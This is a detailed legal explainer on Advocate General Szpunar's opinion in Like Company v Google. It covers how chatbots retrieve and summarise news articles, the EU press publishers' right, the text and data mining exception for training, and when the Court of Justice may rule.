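# What the Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google means for AI services that retrieve and summarise news in Europe

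## What is the case about, and how does a chatbot answer from live news?

*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Case C-250/25) is a dispute between a Hungarian publisher of news websites and Google over answers that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now Gemini, gave about the publisher's articles. A Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, how EU law applies to such answers. The case is the first to reach the Court about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent member of the Court who proposes a legal solution before the judges deliberate, and the judges need not adopt it.

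The case covers only a small part of the dispute between press publishers and AI companies. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, relates the case to the now routine practice of asking chatbots to summarise web content, including news. Publishers object that chatbot providers take articles from their sites without permission or payment. They also fear that readers who get a summary will not visit the site, and that the lost visits will eventually put them out of business.

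### The dispute

Like Company, incorporated in Hungary, runs several web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton and is free to read. The company relies on income from advertisements on the site, and that income varies with the number of visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). A site like this loses income when someone who would otherwise have visited gets the story from a chatbot.

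On 21 July 2023 the site ran an article about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that someone later asked the chatbot to summarise the article, naming the website in the request, and that several details in the resulting summary had no basis in the article. Like Company cites this exchange as an example of a much broader claim. It alleges that between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024 Google repeatedly reproduced its articles and made them available to the public through the chatbot, and that Google also used them to train the language models behind Gemini (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to understand and generate language). Those dates come from *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion. The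 Court's summary from the previous year gave the end date as 7 February 2024.

Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, which Article 15(1) of Directive 2019/790 created to let EU press publishers control certain online uses of their publications by online service providers. Rijo notes that the company confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles. To sue in copyright, a publisher would have to show that the journalist's text is original and that the journalist had transferred the rights. Like Company avoids having to prove this because the press publishers' right belongs to the publisher from the start.

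Like Company argued before the Hungarian court that the answer showed the chatbot had had access to the protected article, and that letting search engines list Like Company's pages did not amount to consent to anything more. Google denied that the answer was a copy. It said the answer mentioned some facts from the article but was mostly "hallucination", meaning fluent text that a model has made up. It added that the chatbot reached no new public, because anyone on the internet could already read the article, and that existing exceptions allowed any copying that had occurred.

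The Budapest Környéki Törvényszék (the Budapest court) decided on 10 March 2025 to put questions to the Court of Justice, which received them on 3 April. In this procedure the national court pauses its case and asks what EU law means. The Budapest court will still decide whether Google infringed anything. The Court of Justice held a hearing on 10 March 2026, at which Like Company's complaint covered Google Search and its AI features as well as Gemini, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Hengeler Mueller, Google's law firm, reports that the European Commission and several member states also argued there. At that point the firm expected the opinion on 3 September, but it came two months later.

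### The four questions

The Budapest court asked two questions about answers (numbers 1 and 4) and two about training (numbers 2 and 3).

In Question 1, the court asks whether a chatbot provider communicates a press publication to the public when an answer displays text that partly matches the publisher's web page and is long enough for the right to protect. It also asks whether it matters that the chatbot "merely predicts the next word" from patterns it has observed. In Question 4, the court asks whether the provider makes a reproduction when a user's instruction matches the text of a press publication or refers to it, and the answer displays some or all of that publication.

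Question 2 is whether training a language model is itself a reproduction, given that training works by observing and matching patterns in text. If it is, question 3 is whether the text and data mining (TDM) exception in Article 4 of the same directive covers it. That exception permits copying lawfully accessible material for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out.

None of the Budapest court's four questions mentions a chatbot looking anything up, although that is almost certainly what happened. The court's account of the technology doesn't clear this up. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, Gemini is not an information retrieval system, yet a few lines later it "uses the Google Search database to collect data". The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars that commented on the reference, called the reference factually murky. The Advocate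 General filled this gap by treating questions 1 and 4 as being about live retrieval, so most of his analysis depends on how that process works.

### From a question to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents in response to a query and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. Google calls this grounding. It is needed because a model's training stops at some date, and the model alone has no information about later news.

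In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot one afternoon, "Why has the ferry across the lake stopped running?" A local paper published an article about it that morning. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), an article that Google funded, describes how Google's version works. Products differ in the details, but the general pattern is as follows.

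1. Search. The user's question goes into the context window, the model's temporary working memory for the conversation. The model writes one or more search queries ("lake ferry suspended", say) and the system sends them to a search engine, which for Gemini is Google Search. Back comes a ranked list of pages. This step need not create a fresh copy of the article, though the search engine will usually hold text from it already.

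2. Fetching. The system requests the newspaper's page, much as a browser would, and the newspaper's server sends it. A complete copy of the article now sits on a machine that the chatbot provider controls. Some systems skip the request and take the text from a copy that the search engine stored earlier.

3. Temporary storage. Software strips out the menus and advertisements, cuts the article into passages and holds them in memory. The copy may last for seconds. It may also last for hours, if the provider keeps it in case other people ask about the ferry. That is a design choice, and an outsider cannot see which way it went.

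4. Selection of passages. Software turns the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the passages by how close they lie to the query. The paragraph about a crack in the hull comes out near the top and the editor's contact details near the bottom. An embedding is not readable text, but the system has to keep the words of the passage too, because the next step uses them.

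5. Insertion into the model's input. The best passages go into the context window next to the user's question, normally word for word and with an instruction to base the answer on them. This makes another copy, of part of the article or, if the article is short, possibly all of it.

6. Writing. The model produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes P(next token | question, passages, answer so far), a probability for every token that could come next; the system picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. The output may be a bare statement that the ferry stopped on Tuesday after an inspection. It may also follow the reporter's own sentences closely, since those sentences are sitting in the input and make their own continuation likely. The closer it keeps to them, the better the argument that the answer is itself a copy.

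7. Display. The finished answer appears on the user's screen, usually with links to the pages behind it. If the answer carries over the article's wording, this is also the point at which the provider may be giving the public access to the article.

The Budapest court's added remark about next-word prediction concerns step 6. A model that has an article in its input can reproduce it sentence by sentence by predicting each next word, so the fact that the words were predicted does not determine whose words they are.

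In steps 2 to 5, the system makes copies while fetching and processing an article, before it shows any answer. The opinion calls these copies technical reproductions. Users never see them, but EU law defines the reproduction right very broadly, covering copying that is "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", in whole or in part. In *Infopaq*, a copyright case about a news-clipping service, the Court held that storing an extract of eleven words could be a reproduction if those words expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Szpunar therefore accepts that RAG may involve technical reproductions, and says their legality depends on the circumstances.

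#### Live pages, indexes and trained models

A search index is a database that a search company builds before anyone asks a question. Its bots visit websites around the clock and record what is there, so that later queries can find the right page quickly. A live fetch is a request sent to the newspaper's server in response to a particular user's question. If the newspaper corrects its ferry article at noon, a live fetch at one o'clock picks up the correction, while an index last refreshed at dawn still has the error.

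It is not entirely clear which of these Gemini does. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes it as gathering information from the web in real time, while Bonadio and colleagues describe the search phase as an ordinary lookup in an index. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that, according to the opinion, the same Google bots collect pages for search and for the chatbot. "Real time" may therefore mean only that Google assembles the answer when the user asks, with some of the text coming from an earlier visit. This makes little difference to the user, but it matters legally because it affects when the copying took place and what the publisher had done by then to prevent it.

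What a model learned in training is different from either. During training, software runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The trained model has no stored collection of articles to look things up in, although it can sometimes repeat passages that appeared many times in its training data. That data also ends at a cut-off date. Bonadio and colleagues put the cut-off of the first Gemini model at February 2023, five months before the dolphin article appeared. They conclude that the article cannot have been in the training data and that the summary most likely came from RAG.

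That reasoning looks right for the one article, provided they have the right version of the model. It does not cover anything Like Company published before February 2023, or later models, but the Advocate General did not need it to. He called the training questions hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on any of the company's articles, and because, in his view, training a language model is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that Article 15 covers.

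After the hearing, Guadamuz (2026) complained in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* that the Advocate General had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably. Guadamuz, who also co-wrote the Google-funded article, sees RAG as more or less an online search for updated information, which may have no connection with what went into the model. The written opinion, however, deals with training and RAG in separate parts.

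### The press publishers' right

Like Company invokes a right that is newer and narrower than copyright. EU legislators created it before chatbots of the present kind existed, with news aggregators and media monitoring services in mind. These businesses earned money by reusing articles, and publishers struggled to get them to take licences. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) to *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) give the aim as recognising the money and organisation that publishers put into journalism.

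The right belongs to press publishers established in an EU member state. A press publication is a collection, mainly of journalistic writing, that forms part of a periodical or regularly updated title, such as a newspaper or news site. It must inform the general public, and a publisher must take editorial responsibility for it. News agencies can qualify as publishers, but academic journals are not press publications, and neither are blogs that no such publisher controls.

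Publishers can enforce this right only against information society service providers. In EU law, these are roughly businesses that offer services online at a user's request, normally for payment, such as search engines and aggregators. Even Bonadio and colleagues, who side with Google on most other points, agree that a chatbot like Gemini counts too.

The publisher has two exclusive rights against such a provider, both taken from an older copyright directive of 2001. The reproduction right lets the publisher authorise or prohibit copying, including partial and temporary copying. The right of making available to the public covers giving people access to protected material at a time and place each person chooses, typically by putting an article on a website. A provider can infringe the reproduction right by copying an article internally, even if it never shows the copy to anyone, so the steps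 between fetching an article and writing an answer matter legally.

The press publishers' right lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication. For the dolphin article of July 2023, it expired at the end of 2025, before the Court held its hearing. Like Company can still sue over what Google did while the right was in force, but the right no longer prevents anyone from reusing the article. The journalist's copyright, if there is one, lasts decades longer. For an AI product that answers questions about this week's news, the two-year term covers nearly everything of commercial interest, though use of a newspaper's archive mostly falls outside it.

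Several uses fall outside the right altogether:

- Private or non-commercial uses by individual users. Someone who sends a friend a copied article does not infringe it. This has a consequence for question 4. Bonadio and colleagues argue that the user who asks for a summary, and not the chatbot provider, is responsible for the output. If the Court agreed, then in the ordinary case of a private person asking out of curiosity there would be no infringer at all.
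- Hyperlinks. The links under a chatbot's answer are free, whatever one thinks of the text above them.
- Mere facts. That the ferry stopped on Tuesday because of a crack in the hull is anybody's to repeat, even if one reporter spent a week finding it out. This limit stands in the recitals and not in Article 15 itself. The right protects the form of expression, the particular way an article tells its story, as distinct from the facts it reports.
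- Individual words or very short extracts. The European Parliament and Council set no word count. They wrote only that such snippets are unlikely to undermine a publisher's investment, and that nobody should read the exclusion so generously that the right stops working.

The parties disputed the last of these in Hungary. Like Company argues that a provider may use at most an article's title without permission. It also opposes defining "very short" as a percentage of the article's length, because that could allow several paragraphs of a long investigation. Google maintains that its answers stayed within the limit.

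Besides the exclusions, the general exceptions in EU copyright law also apply to the press publishers' right. They include quotation for criticism or review, certain temporary copies, and text and data mining (TDM).

Article 15 does not make protection depend on a paywall, so it can also cover a free site like balatonkornyeke.hu. The same Advocate General addressed this point again on 19 November 2026, in an opinion on a Belgian law about payments to publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that the right does not apply where publishers themselves put their publications on an online service. But a provider that reuses an article the publisher has already put online carries out a separate act, which falls within the publisher's exclusive right. On this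 view, Google cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that the dolphin article was free to read.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reports that the Advocate General in Like Company v Google advises the judges to declare the two questions about training inadmissible, but adds that the text and data mining (TDM) exception generally permits training on protected works. He proposes that a chatbot's use of a fetched article in its answers can infringe the publisher's right in two ways. The first is unlawful access, chiefly by getting round effective measures such as a paywall. The second is recognisable reuse, where the answer repeats so much of the article's form of expression that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the chatbot provider liable for such acts if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures that counter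 them credibly and effectively.

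## Is the opinion binding, and when will the Court rule?

The opinion is advice to the Court and does not bind the judges, Google or anyone else. The judges have begun to deliberate but have not announced a date for the judgment. It may come between May and September 2027, an estimate based on a handful of recent copyright cases.

### What an Advocate General does

The Court of Justice has 27 judges, one from each member state, and eleven Advocates General. When a case raises a new point of law, one of them studies the file and takes part in the hearing before writing the opinion. The Advocate General represents neither side, has no vote and does not attend the judges' deliberations.

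The judges deliberate in secret and issue a single text without dissents, and text that many people have to agree on tends to be short. An opinion has one author, who can set out the alternatives and argue for or against them. Szpunar's opinion has 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes, by Rijo's count. Szpunar says it is much longer than usual because he wanted to help the Court with the hypothetical questions too, although he advises the Court to leave them aside.

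Neither Google nor Like Company can file a reply to the opinion. The Court can reopen the hearing if it lacks information or if it may decide the case on an argument that nobody has debated, but it seldom does.

### Who has to follow the opinion

Some early news coverage blurred the difference between an opinion and a judgment. Schurter (2026) reported the opinion under the headline *Urteil zu KI-Chatbots in Europa* ("Judgment on AI chatbots in Europe"), although the Court has not yet ruled. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) correctly attributed the view to an adviser. Rijo's description of the opinion as "a strong signal rather than the final word" is about right.

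The judges can adopt Szpunar's reasoning, reach the same result for different reasons, or reject his opinion. They could also decline to answer. The European Commission argued that the reference was inadmissible, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Szpunar disagreed, though he conceded that the Budapest court had described the technology imprecisely and had not properly explained why Like Company counts as a press publisher. He thought the Court had enough information to give a useful answer and ought to guide a court "which is evidently lost in the AI landscape". If the judges agreed with the Commission, there would be no ruling on chatbots.

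National judges may read the opinion and cite it, much as they would cite a good textbook, but none of them has to.

The opinion does not bind companies either, so nobody can sue a chatbot provider for disregarding it. Publishers can still sue for infringement of the press publishers' right, which member states have written into their national laws and which applies regardless of Szpunar's view. Companies have reason to take the opinion seriously because it is a well-informed prediction of how the Court will read that right. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* concluded from it that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. Publishers can also quote the opinion in licensing talks, where the likely outcome of a lawsuit affects the price.

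The opinion deserves more weight on live retrieval, where Szpunar is asking the Court for a ruling, than on training. He warns that on hypothetical matters, chiefly training, he sometimes gives only a provisional view, which he may refine in later cases. If the Court agrees with him that the training questions are inadmissible, its judgment will not deal with training. His view that the TDM exception generally permits training would then remain one Advocate General's opinion, which might persuade national courts but would not bind them.

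### How often the Court agrees with its Advocates General

Lawyers usually say that the Court follows its Advocates General most of the time. A Mondaq article on the separate *Google Android* competition case refers to "empirical evidence" that the Court agrees with them in the majority of cases, but gives no figure.

The most often quoted figure comes from a 2016 econometric study by Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla of the Advocate General's influence on the Court. They looked at actions for annulment, in which a claimant asks the Court to strike down an EU measure. The Court was about 67 percent more likely to annul a measure if the Advocate General had recommended annulment than if he had recommended dismissing the case. This figure doesn't directly measure how often the Court's decision matches the Advocate General's advice, though people often misread it as a 67 percent agreement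 rate.

The study is also an imperfect guide to *Like Company*. An annulment action has a fairly clear outcome, since the Court either annuls the measure or leaves it in force. *Like Company* is a reference, in which the Court interprets the law and can accept an Advocate General's conclusion while changing the test that leads to it. For a company designing a chatbot, the test matters more than who wins. A statistical link also cannot show how much the opinion influenced the judges, since an Advocate General and fifteen judges may agree simply because the law clearly supports one answer.

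Recent copyright cases are closer to this one, and in four of them the Court broadly went along with the opinion:

- *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-797/23) concerned an Italian scheme under which a regulator sets the payment that online services owe to press publishers. Szpunar advised that member states may support publishers in this way if they respect freedom of contract, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar* (2025), the Court's press release on that opinion. The Court "substantially endorsed" his view, as Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*, puts it.
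- *Mio/konektra* (C-580/23 and C-795/23) concerned copyright in furniture, including how to prove infringement. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, reports broad agreement, again with Szpunar.
- *Pelham II* (C-590/23) was about whether a musician who samples a recording can rely on the exception for pastiche. The Advocate General there was Nicholas Emiliou, and the law firm De Bandt says the Court substantially endorsed his approach.
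- *Thuiskopie* (C-496/24) asked whether the copies that streaming services store on a user's device for offline listening or viewing count as private copying. The Advocate General said no, and so did the Court, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Four out of four is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and words like "broadly" and "substantially" leave room for differences on the kind of detail that would matter here.

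#### Where the Court departed from Szpunar

*VG Bild-Kunst* (C-392/19) was a German dispute about framing, which means displaying an image from another website inside one's own page. In September 2020 Szpunar advised the Court that a site needs the rightholder's permission if the framed image loads automatically. He said no permission was needed if the user has to click a link first, even if the frame gets round the rightholder's technical measures against framing. The Court disagreed in March 2021, holding that framing requires permission when it circumvents such measures.

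The Court only partly followed Szpunar in the first *Pelham* case (C-476/17), which concerned a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. He had argued that taking any extract of a recording, however short, requires the producer's permission. In 2019 the Court accepted that even a very short sample can be a reproduction, unless the musician has altered it so much that listeners can no longer recognise it.

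In *Like Company*, Szpunar proposes that circumventing effective technical measures can make the use of an article unlawful, and that an answer infringes if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression. These ideas resemble the ones the Court preferred to his own in the earlier cases, which is some reason to expect the judges to accept the general approach.

The European Copyright Society's comments on the reference are a weaker reason to expect the Court to accept the details of Szpunar's opinion. Szpunar adds that the reuse must go so far that the user no longer needs the original. The Society proposed no comparable test, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog. It urged the Court to rule only on the press publishers' right, and not to base general rules on facts that are still unclear. The Court could follow that advice by answering more narrowly than Szpunar does, and still agree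 with him about most of the law.

### When the judgment may come

The Court held its hearing eleven months after it received the reference, and the opinion followed almost eight months after that. Hengeler Mueller (2026) reports that the case went to the Grand Chamber, the panel of fifteen judges that hears the Court's most important cases. Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under deliberation in late November, and no date for the judgment has appeared since. The Court normally announces the date only a few weeks ahead.

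The gap between opinion and judgment in other copyright references gives a rough idea of the wait. The table covers the four recent cases above and *VG Bild-Kunst*, an older case that also came from the Grand Chamber. The opinion dates for *Pelham II* and *Mio/konektra* come from *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (Emiliou, 2025) and Bardehle Pagenberg's *Mastering Complexities In EU Copyright Law*. *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (Rosati, 2026) gives the judgment date for *Pelham II*, and Digital Policy Alert gives both dates for *Thuiskopie*.

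| Case | Subject | Opinion | Judgment | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VG Bild-Kunst* (C-392/19) | Framing of images | 10 September 2020 | 9 March 2021 | 180 days |
| *Thuiskopie* (C-496/24) | Offline streaming copies | 2 October 2025 | 16 April 2026 | 196 days |
| *Mio/konektra* (C-580/23, C-795/23) | Furniture design | 8 May 2025 | Early December 2025 | About 210 days |
| *Pelham II* (C-590/23) | Sampling and pastiche | 17 June 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 301 days |
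| *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-797/23) | Payment for press publishers | 10 July 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 306 days |

The intervals run from 180 to 306 days. Counted from 3 November 2026, an interval in that range would put the judgment between 2 May and 5 September 2027, and the middle interval of about 210 days would put it at the start of June. The Court rarely delivers judgments between mid-July and the end of August because of its summer break, so a judgment not ready by mid-July would probably be delayed until September.

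The later end looks somewhat more likely. *Pelham II* and *Meta*, the most recent Grand Chamber cases in the table, each took about ten months. *Thuiskopie* took less than seven, but it went to the smaller Second Chamber, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Streaming Without Copying*. The Grand Chamber needed only six months for *VG Bild-Kunst*, though. *Like Company* is the Court's first generative AI case and its opinion is unusually long, which could slow the judges down. But they could save time by accepting Szpunar's advice to skip the training questions.

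Five cases are also too few to show how short or long the wait can be. In *YouTube and Cyando*, a Grand Chamber case about platforms' liability for users' uploads, more than eleven months passed between the opinion in July 2020 and the judgment in June 2021. A similar wait here would last until October 2027. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) predicted in July 2025 that no ruling would come before 2027, and that still looks right.

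### What follows a judgment

After the judgment, the case goes back to Budapest, where the national court must apply the Court's interpretation to facts that are still partly unsettled. It has to check that Like Company is a press publisher within the meaning of the directive, and then establish what the chatbot did with the company's articles.

Like Company could lose even if the Court adopts Szpunar's tests in full. According to Rijo, Szpunar finds that the only exchange the company produced as evidence, the summary of the dolphin article, does not appear to amount to infringement. The ruling could help other publishers more than it helps Like Company.

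The Court of Justice of the European Union notes that its ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. In the *Meta* judgment, as Rosati reports, the Court held that Article 15(1) fully harmonises the rights it gives to publishers, so member states cannot define those rights differently. A court in Paris or Madrid would therefore have to read the reproduction right in the same way as the court in Budapest. If a national court thought the judgment left something unclear, it could send the Court of Justice its own questions.

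The ruling would affect companies through these courts. It would not order OpenAI or Perplexity to do anything, since neither is a party to the case. But a publisher that sued either of them in a member state could rely on it from the day of the judgment.

#### Past conduct

A preliminary ruling normally applies to the past as well as the future. The Court reasons that its interpretation explains what a rule meant from the start rather than creating a new one, so national courts must apply that meaning to events before the judgment.

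Suppose a French newspaper published an article in March 2025, a chatbot gave users a close copy of it that summer, and the Court rules in June 2027 that such answers infringe. The newspaper can sue over the 2025 answers, and the chatbot provider cannot defend itself by saying that nobody knew the law at the time. The provider might still escape damages for other reasons, such as the newspaper suing too late under French law.

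Such claims can go back only so far. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put the directive into national law, and the press publishers' right does not cover anything first published before 6 June 2019. The right lasts two years, so a chatbot's answer can infringe it only if the article was still protected at the time. Court decisions that are already final generally stand even if the ruling shows they were wrong.

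The Court can limit a ruling's effect to the future, but it does so only in exceptional cases. The people concerned must have acted in good faith, applying the ruling to the past must risk serious difficulties, and the Court must impose the limit in the judgment itself. Chatbot providers should not count on this. A provider that waits for the judgment before changing its product risks having the ruling applied to everything the product does in the meantime.

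### Are other European cases waiting?

No European case about retrieval-based answers is publicly known to be on hold until the *Like Company* judgment. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, a law firm's list of European disputes current to about June 2026, marks none as paused for this reason. The firm says the list can never be complete because not all cases become public. National judges can also wait without formally pausing a case, by scheduling a hearing for after the judgment.

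Most of the pending cases on the list are about training, or about models repeating their training material. In Munich, for example, the publisher Penguin Random House is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT outputs that resemble a series of children's books, and argues that the model must have memorised them. The Italian media companies RTI and Medusa are suing Perplexity, whose product answers questions from live web searches. The tracker describes their complaint as one about training on films and television programmes, to which the press publishers' right would not apply, so it is not an obvious case to wait for the ruling.

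Courts have already decided two cases that did involve news and AI summaries, and the publishers lost both. In the Netherlands, DPG Media and two Mediahuis companies sued HowardsHome over AI-made summaries, relying on the press publishers' right among other claims. The Amsterdam District Court held in late 2024 that exceptions, including the one for text and data mining, justified the use. It also found the publishers' opt-out invalid because their robots.txt file (which lists what automated visitors may fetch) excluded only certain AI bots.

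The other decision came from a Hungarian appeal court on 3 December 2024, a few months before the Budapest court sent its questions to the Court of Justice. A publisher had sued the operator of a search engine that showed AI-generated snippets of articles. The appeal court held that the TDM exception allowed the operator to download and store the articles in its index to produce these snippets, because the publisher had not opted out in the form the law requires. The ruling in *Like Company* could confirm or undercut the reasoning in both decisions, depending on how much of the retrieval process the Court finds the TDM exception covers.

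Kluwer Copyright Blog lists two further Hungarian references to the Court of Justice on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26). These may let the Court answer questions it leaves open in *Like Company*.

*Streamz* (C-663/24), the Belgian case on payments to publishers, also involves Article 15, though not chatbots. If the Court decides *Streamz* first and accepts Szpunar's view on the reuse of articles that are already online, Google's free-access defence in *Like Company* will be much weaker.

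## Why is live retrieval treated differently from training a model?

Szpunar treats live retrieval and training differently mainly because Article 15(1) gives press publishers rights only over the "online use" of their publications. In his view, a chatbot provider uses an article online when its system fetches it to answer someone's question, but a company that trains a language model on the same article does not. The distinction does not depend on which practice costs publishers more.

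### Training

The Court answers a national court's questions only if the answers could help that court decide its case. Szpunar gives two reasons why the training questions fail this test, and either would be enough.

One reason is the lack of evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Wolters Kluwer's early commentary *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the legality of training "the billion-euro question" but found its connection to the facts of the case "spurious at best".

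The other reason is legal, and it matters more to other publishers. The directive does not define "online use". Training takes place on the developer's own machines, with a dataset already collected, and does not deliver the article to anyone online. Collecting the dataset usually does happen online, though, since a bot has to download the article from the publisher's site. The recitals support Szpunar's reading that training is not an online use, because the services they refer to, such as news aggregators, reuse articles in what they offer to people online. But "use" is a broad word, and the judges could disagree.

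If the judges agree with the Advocate General, a publisher that relies only on the press publishers' right, as Like Company does, cannot stop anyone from training a model on its articles. Even a developer that ignored the publisher's opt-out would not infringe that right. The publisher would have to sue for copyright infringement and prove that its articles are original and that the rights in them were transferred to it, which Like Company wanted to avoid.

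Szpunar nevertheless discusses copyright, covering training on protected works of every kind. He first asks whether training involves copying at all. Bonadio and colleagues argue that training as such is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues instead that training may well involve reproduction. Szpunar also finds that training involves acts of reproduction, so a developer needs permission or an exception.

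He provisionally concludes that the TDM exception normally supplies one. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including patterns. Training fits this fairly well, since its purpose is to pick up patterns in language. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright*, a sponsored article by a law firm, objected that mining is only part of training. Szpunar considered the exception's wording, context and purpose and took the view that it covers training.

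Szpunar then checked this result against the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. He concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading. Schrepel's review of the opinion's claims about the market shows that some of them weigh against this conclusion. A market for training licences already exists (point 122), and free training would reduce the revenue from it (point 135). Other claims support the conclusion, namely that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such (point 130) and that licensing works one by one would carry considerable transaction costs (point 137). Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, so the economic argument is less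 well supported than the argument from the directive's text.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the exception's two conditions. First, the developer must have lawful access to the material. It may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (free online collections of pirated books and papers), or get round technical protection. Second, the rightholder must not have opted out. For online material the opt-out must be machine-readable, and Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google's own control, Google-Extended. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current bots reliably understand it.

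A publisher cannot easily check whether a developer has respected its opt-out. Szpunar points to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which makes providers of large models publish a summary of their training data. The European Copyright Society (2025) notes that legislators added this duty, and a duty to have a policy on opt-outs, in the final stage of negotiations. A summary may show that a developer used news sites in general without showing whether it used a particular article, which is roughly the problem Like Company had.

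Google welcomed this part of the opinion. According to AFP's *IA* (2026), a spokesperson said Szpunar recognises that EU law allows companies to train AI models on publicly accessible information. That description is broader than the exception, which does not cover a public article if the publisher has validly opted out or the developer copied it from a pirate site. Google did add that publishers can object to the use of their content.

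### Retrieval

In RAG, the system retrieves an article because a user has asked a question online, and the provider sends back an answer that draws on the article's text. The article is used while the service is being delivered, so this is much easier to call an online use than training that a developer did on its own machines months earlier.

That brings RAG within the scope of the press publishers' right but, as Cornelißen points out, does not yet mean that anyone has infringed it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar sees the right as protecting the investment in a publication without giving publishers a monopoly on the news itself. Infringement still requires unlawful access or recognisable reuse.

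The factual basis here is weaker than the legal one. Szpunar writes only that the chatbot has "presumably" used Like Company's articles. Retrieval is still the most likely explanation for the dolphin summary. But Rijo reports that the answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, and the article mentioned no pool. A model can invent details like these with the article in its input or with only the user's question. The Budapest court may need Google's records to find out whether the chatbot had the article in its input.

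#### Answers in the EU, training elsewhere

Copyright and related rights are territorial, so each country's law governs acts on its own territory. If a company trains its model in California, it is doubtful whether a publisher can use EU law to object to the copying there. But when its chatbot answers a reader in Budapest, the company is serving someone in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Szpunar concludes that Article 15(1) may regulate this use without breaching territoriality.

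The Court reasoned similarly in *Football Dataco* (C-173/11), a 2012 case about sports databases. It held that a company that sends data from a server in one member state to users it targets in another also acts in the users' country. Guadamuz reports that Google's counsel accepted at the hearing that Hungarian law could apply to an output, but argued that it could not apply to training abroad.

A provider therefore cannot avoid liability for its answers by moving its training outside the EU. The position is less clear if the fetched copy is also held abroad. Suppose a server in Oregon holds the article for a few seconds and then sends a purely factual answer to Budapest. On a strict view of territoriality, the copying took place in the United States and no protected material reached Hungary. A publisher whose only complaint is that the system bypassed its paywall might then struggle to bring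 the case under EU law. The Court's press release contains no rule for servers abroad.

The EU relies more on regulation for training abroad. According to the recitals to the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have an opt-out policy, wherever the model was trained. A provider that breaches this duty can be fined, but the breach does not make the training copyright infringement.

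### Can a RAG provider rely on an exception?

According to the law firm William Fry, Google relies on two copyright exceptions, for text and data mining and for temporary copies. If either covered all of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), live retrieval would be about as legally safe for providers as Szpunar thinks training is.

The Advocate General does not give copies made during retrieval that general protection. He writes that technical reproductions are "legally relevant or freely permitted" depending on the circumstances, and that the answer can itself be a reproduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union mentions the TDM exception only in connection with training, and no heading in the opinion's part on retrieval names either exception. So some copying during retrieval needs no permission, but providers still have reason to argue about which rule allows it.

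#### Text and data mining

Google has a decent argument that live retrieval counts as mining, because the definition is broad. A RAG system analyses passages automatically and generates an answer, which is information in the ordinary sense. Article 4 also lists the press publishers' right among the rights it limits. If that right covers only online uses, and training is not an online use, legislators presumably had some other kind of mining in mind. They could plausibly have meant automated searching through news articles, though they may have listed the right only to be thorough. The Amsterdam and Hungarian courts that ruled against publishers in 2024 both applied the exception to services with AI-made summaries or snippets.

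The main argument against Google is about the purpose of the copying. Article 4 permits copies for text and data mining, and a RAG system does analyse passages to pick the best ones, but it then puts the text of those passages into the model's input so that the model can use what they report. That looks more like reading an article to retell it than looking for patterns. The exception also covers only copying, not making available to the public, so it cannot justify showing users a text that follows the article closely.

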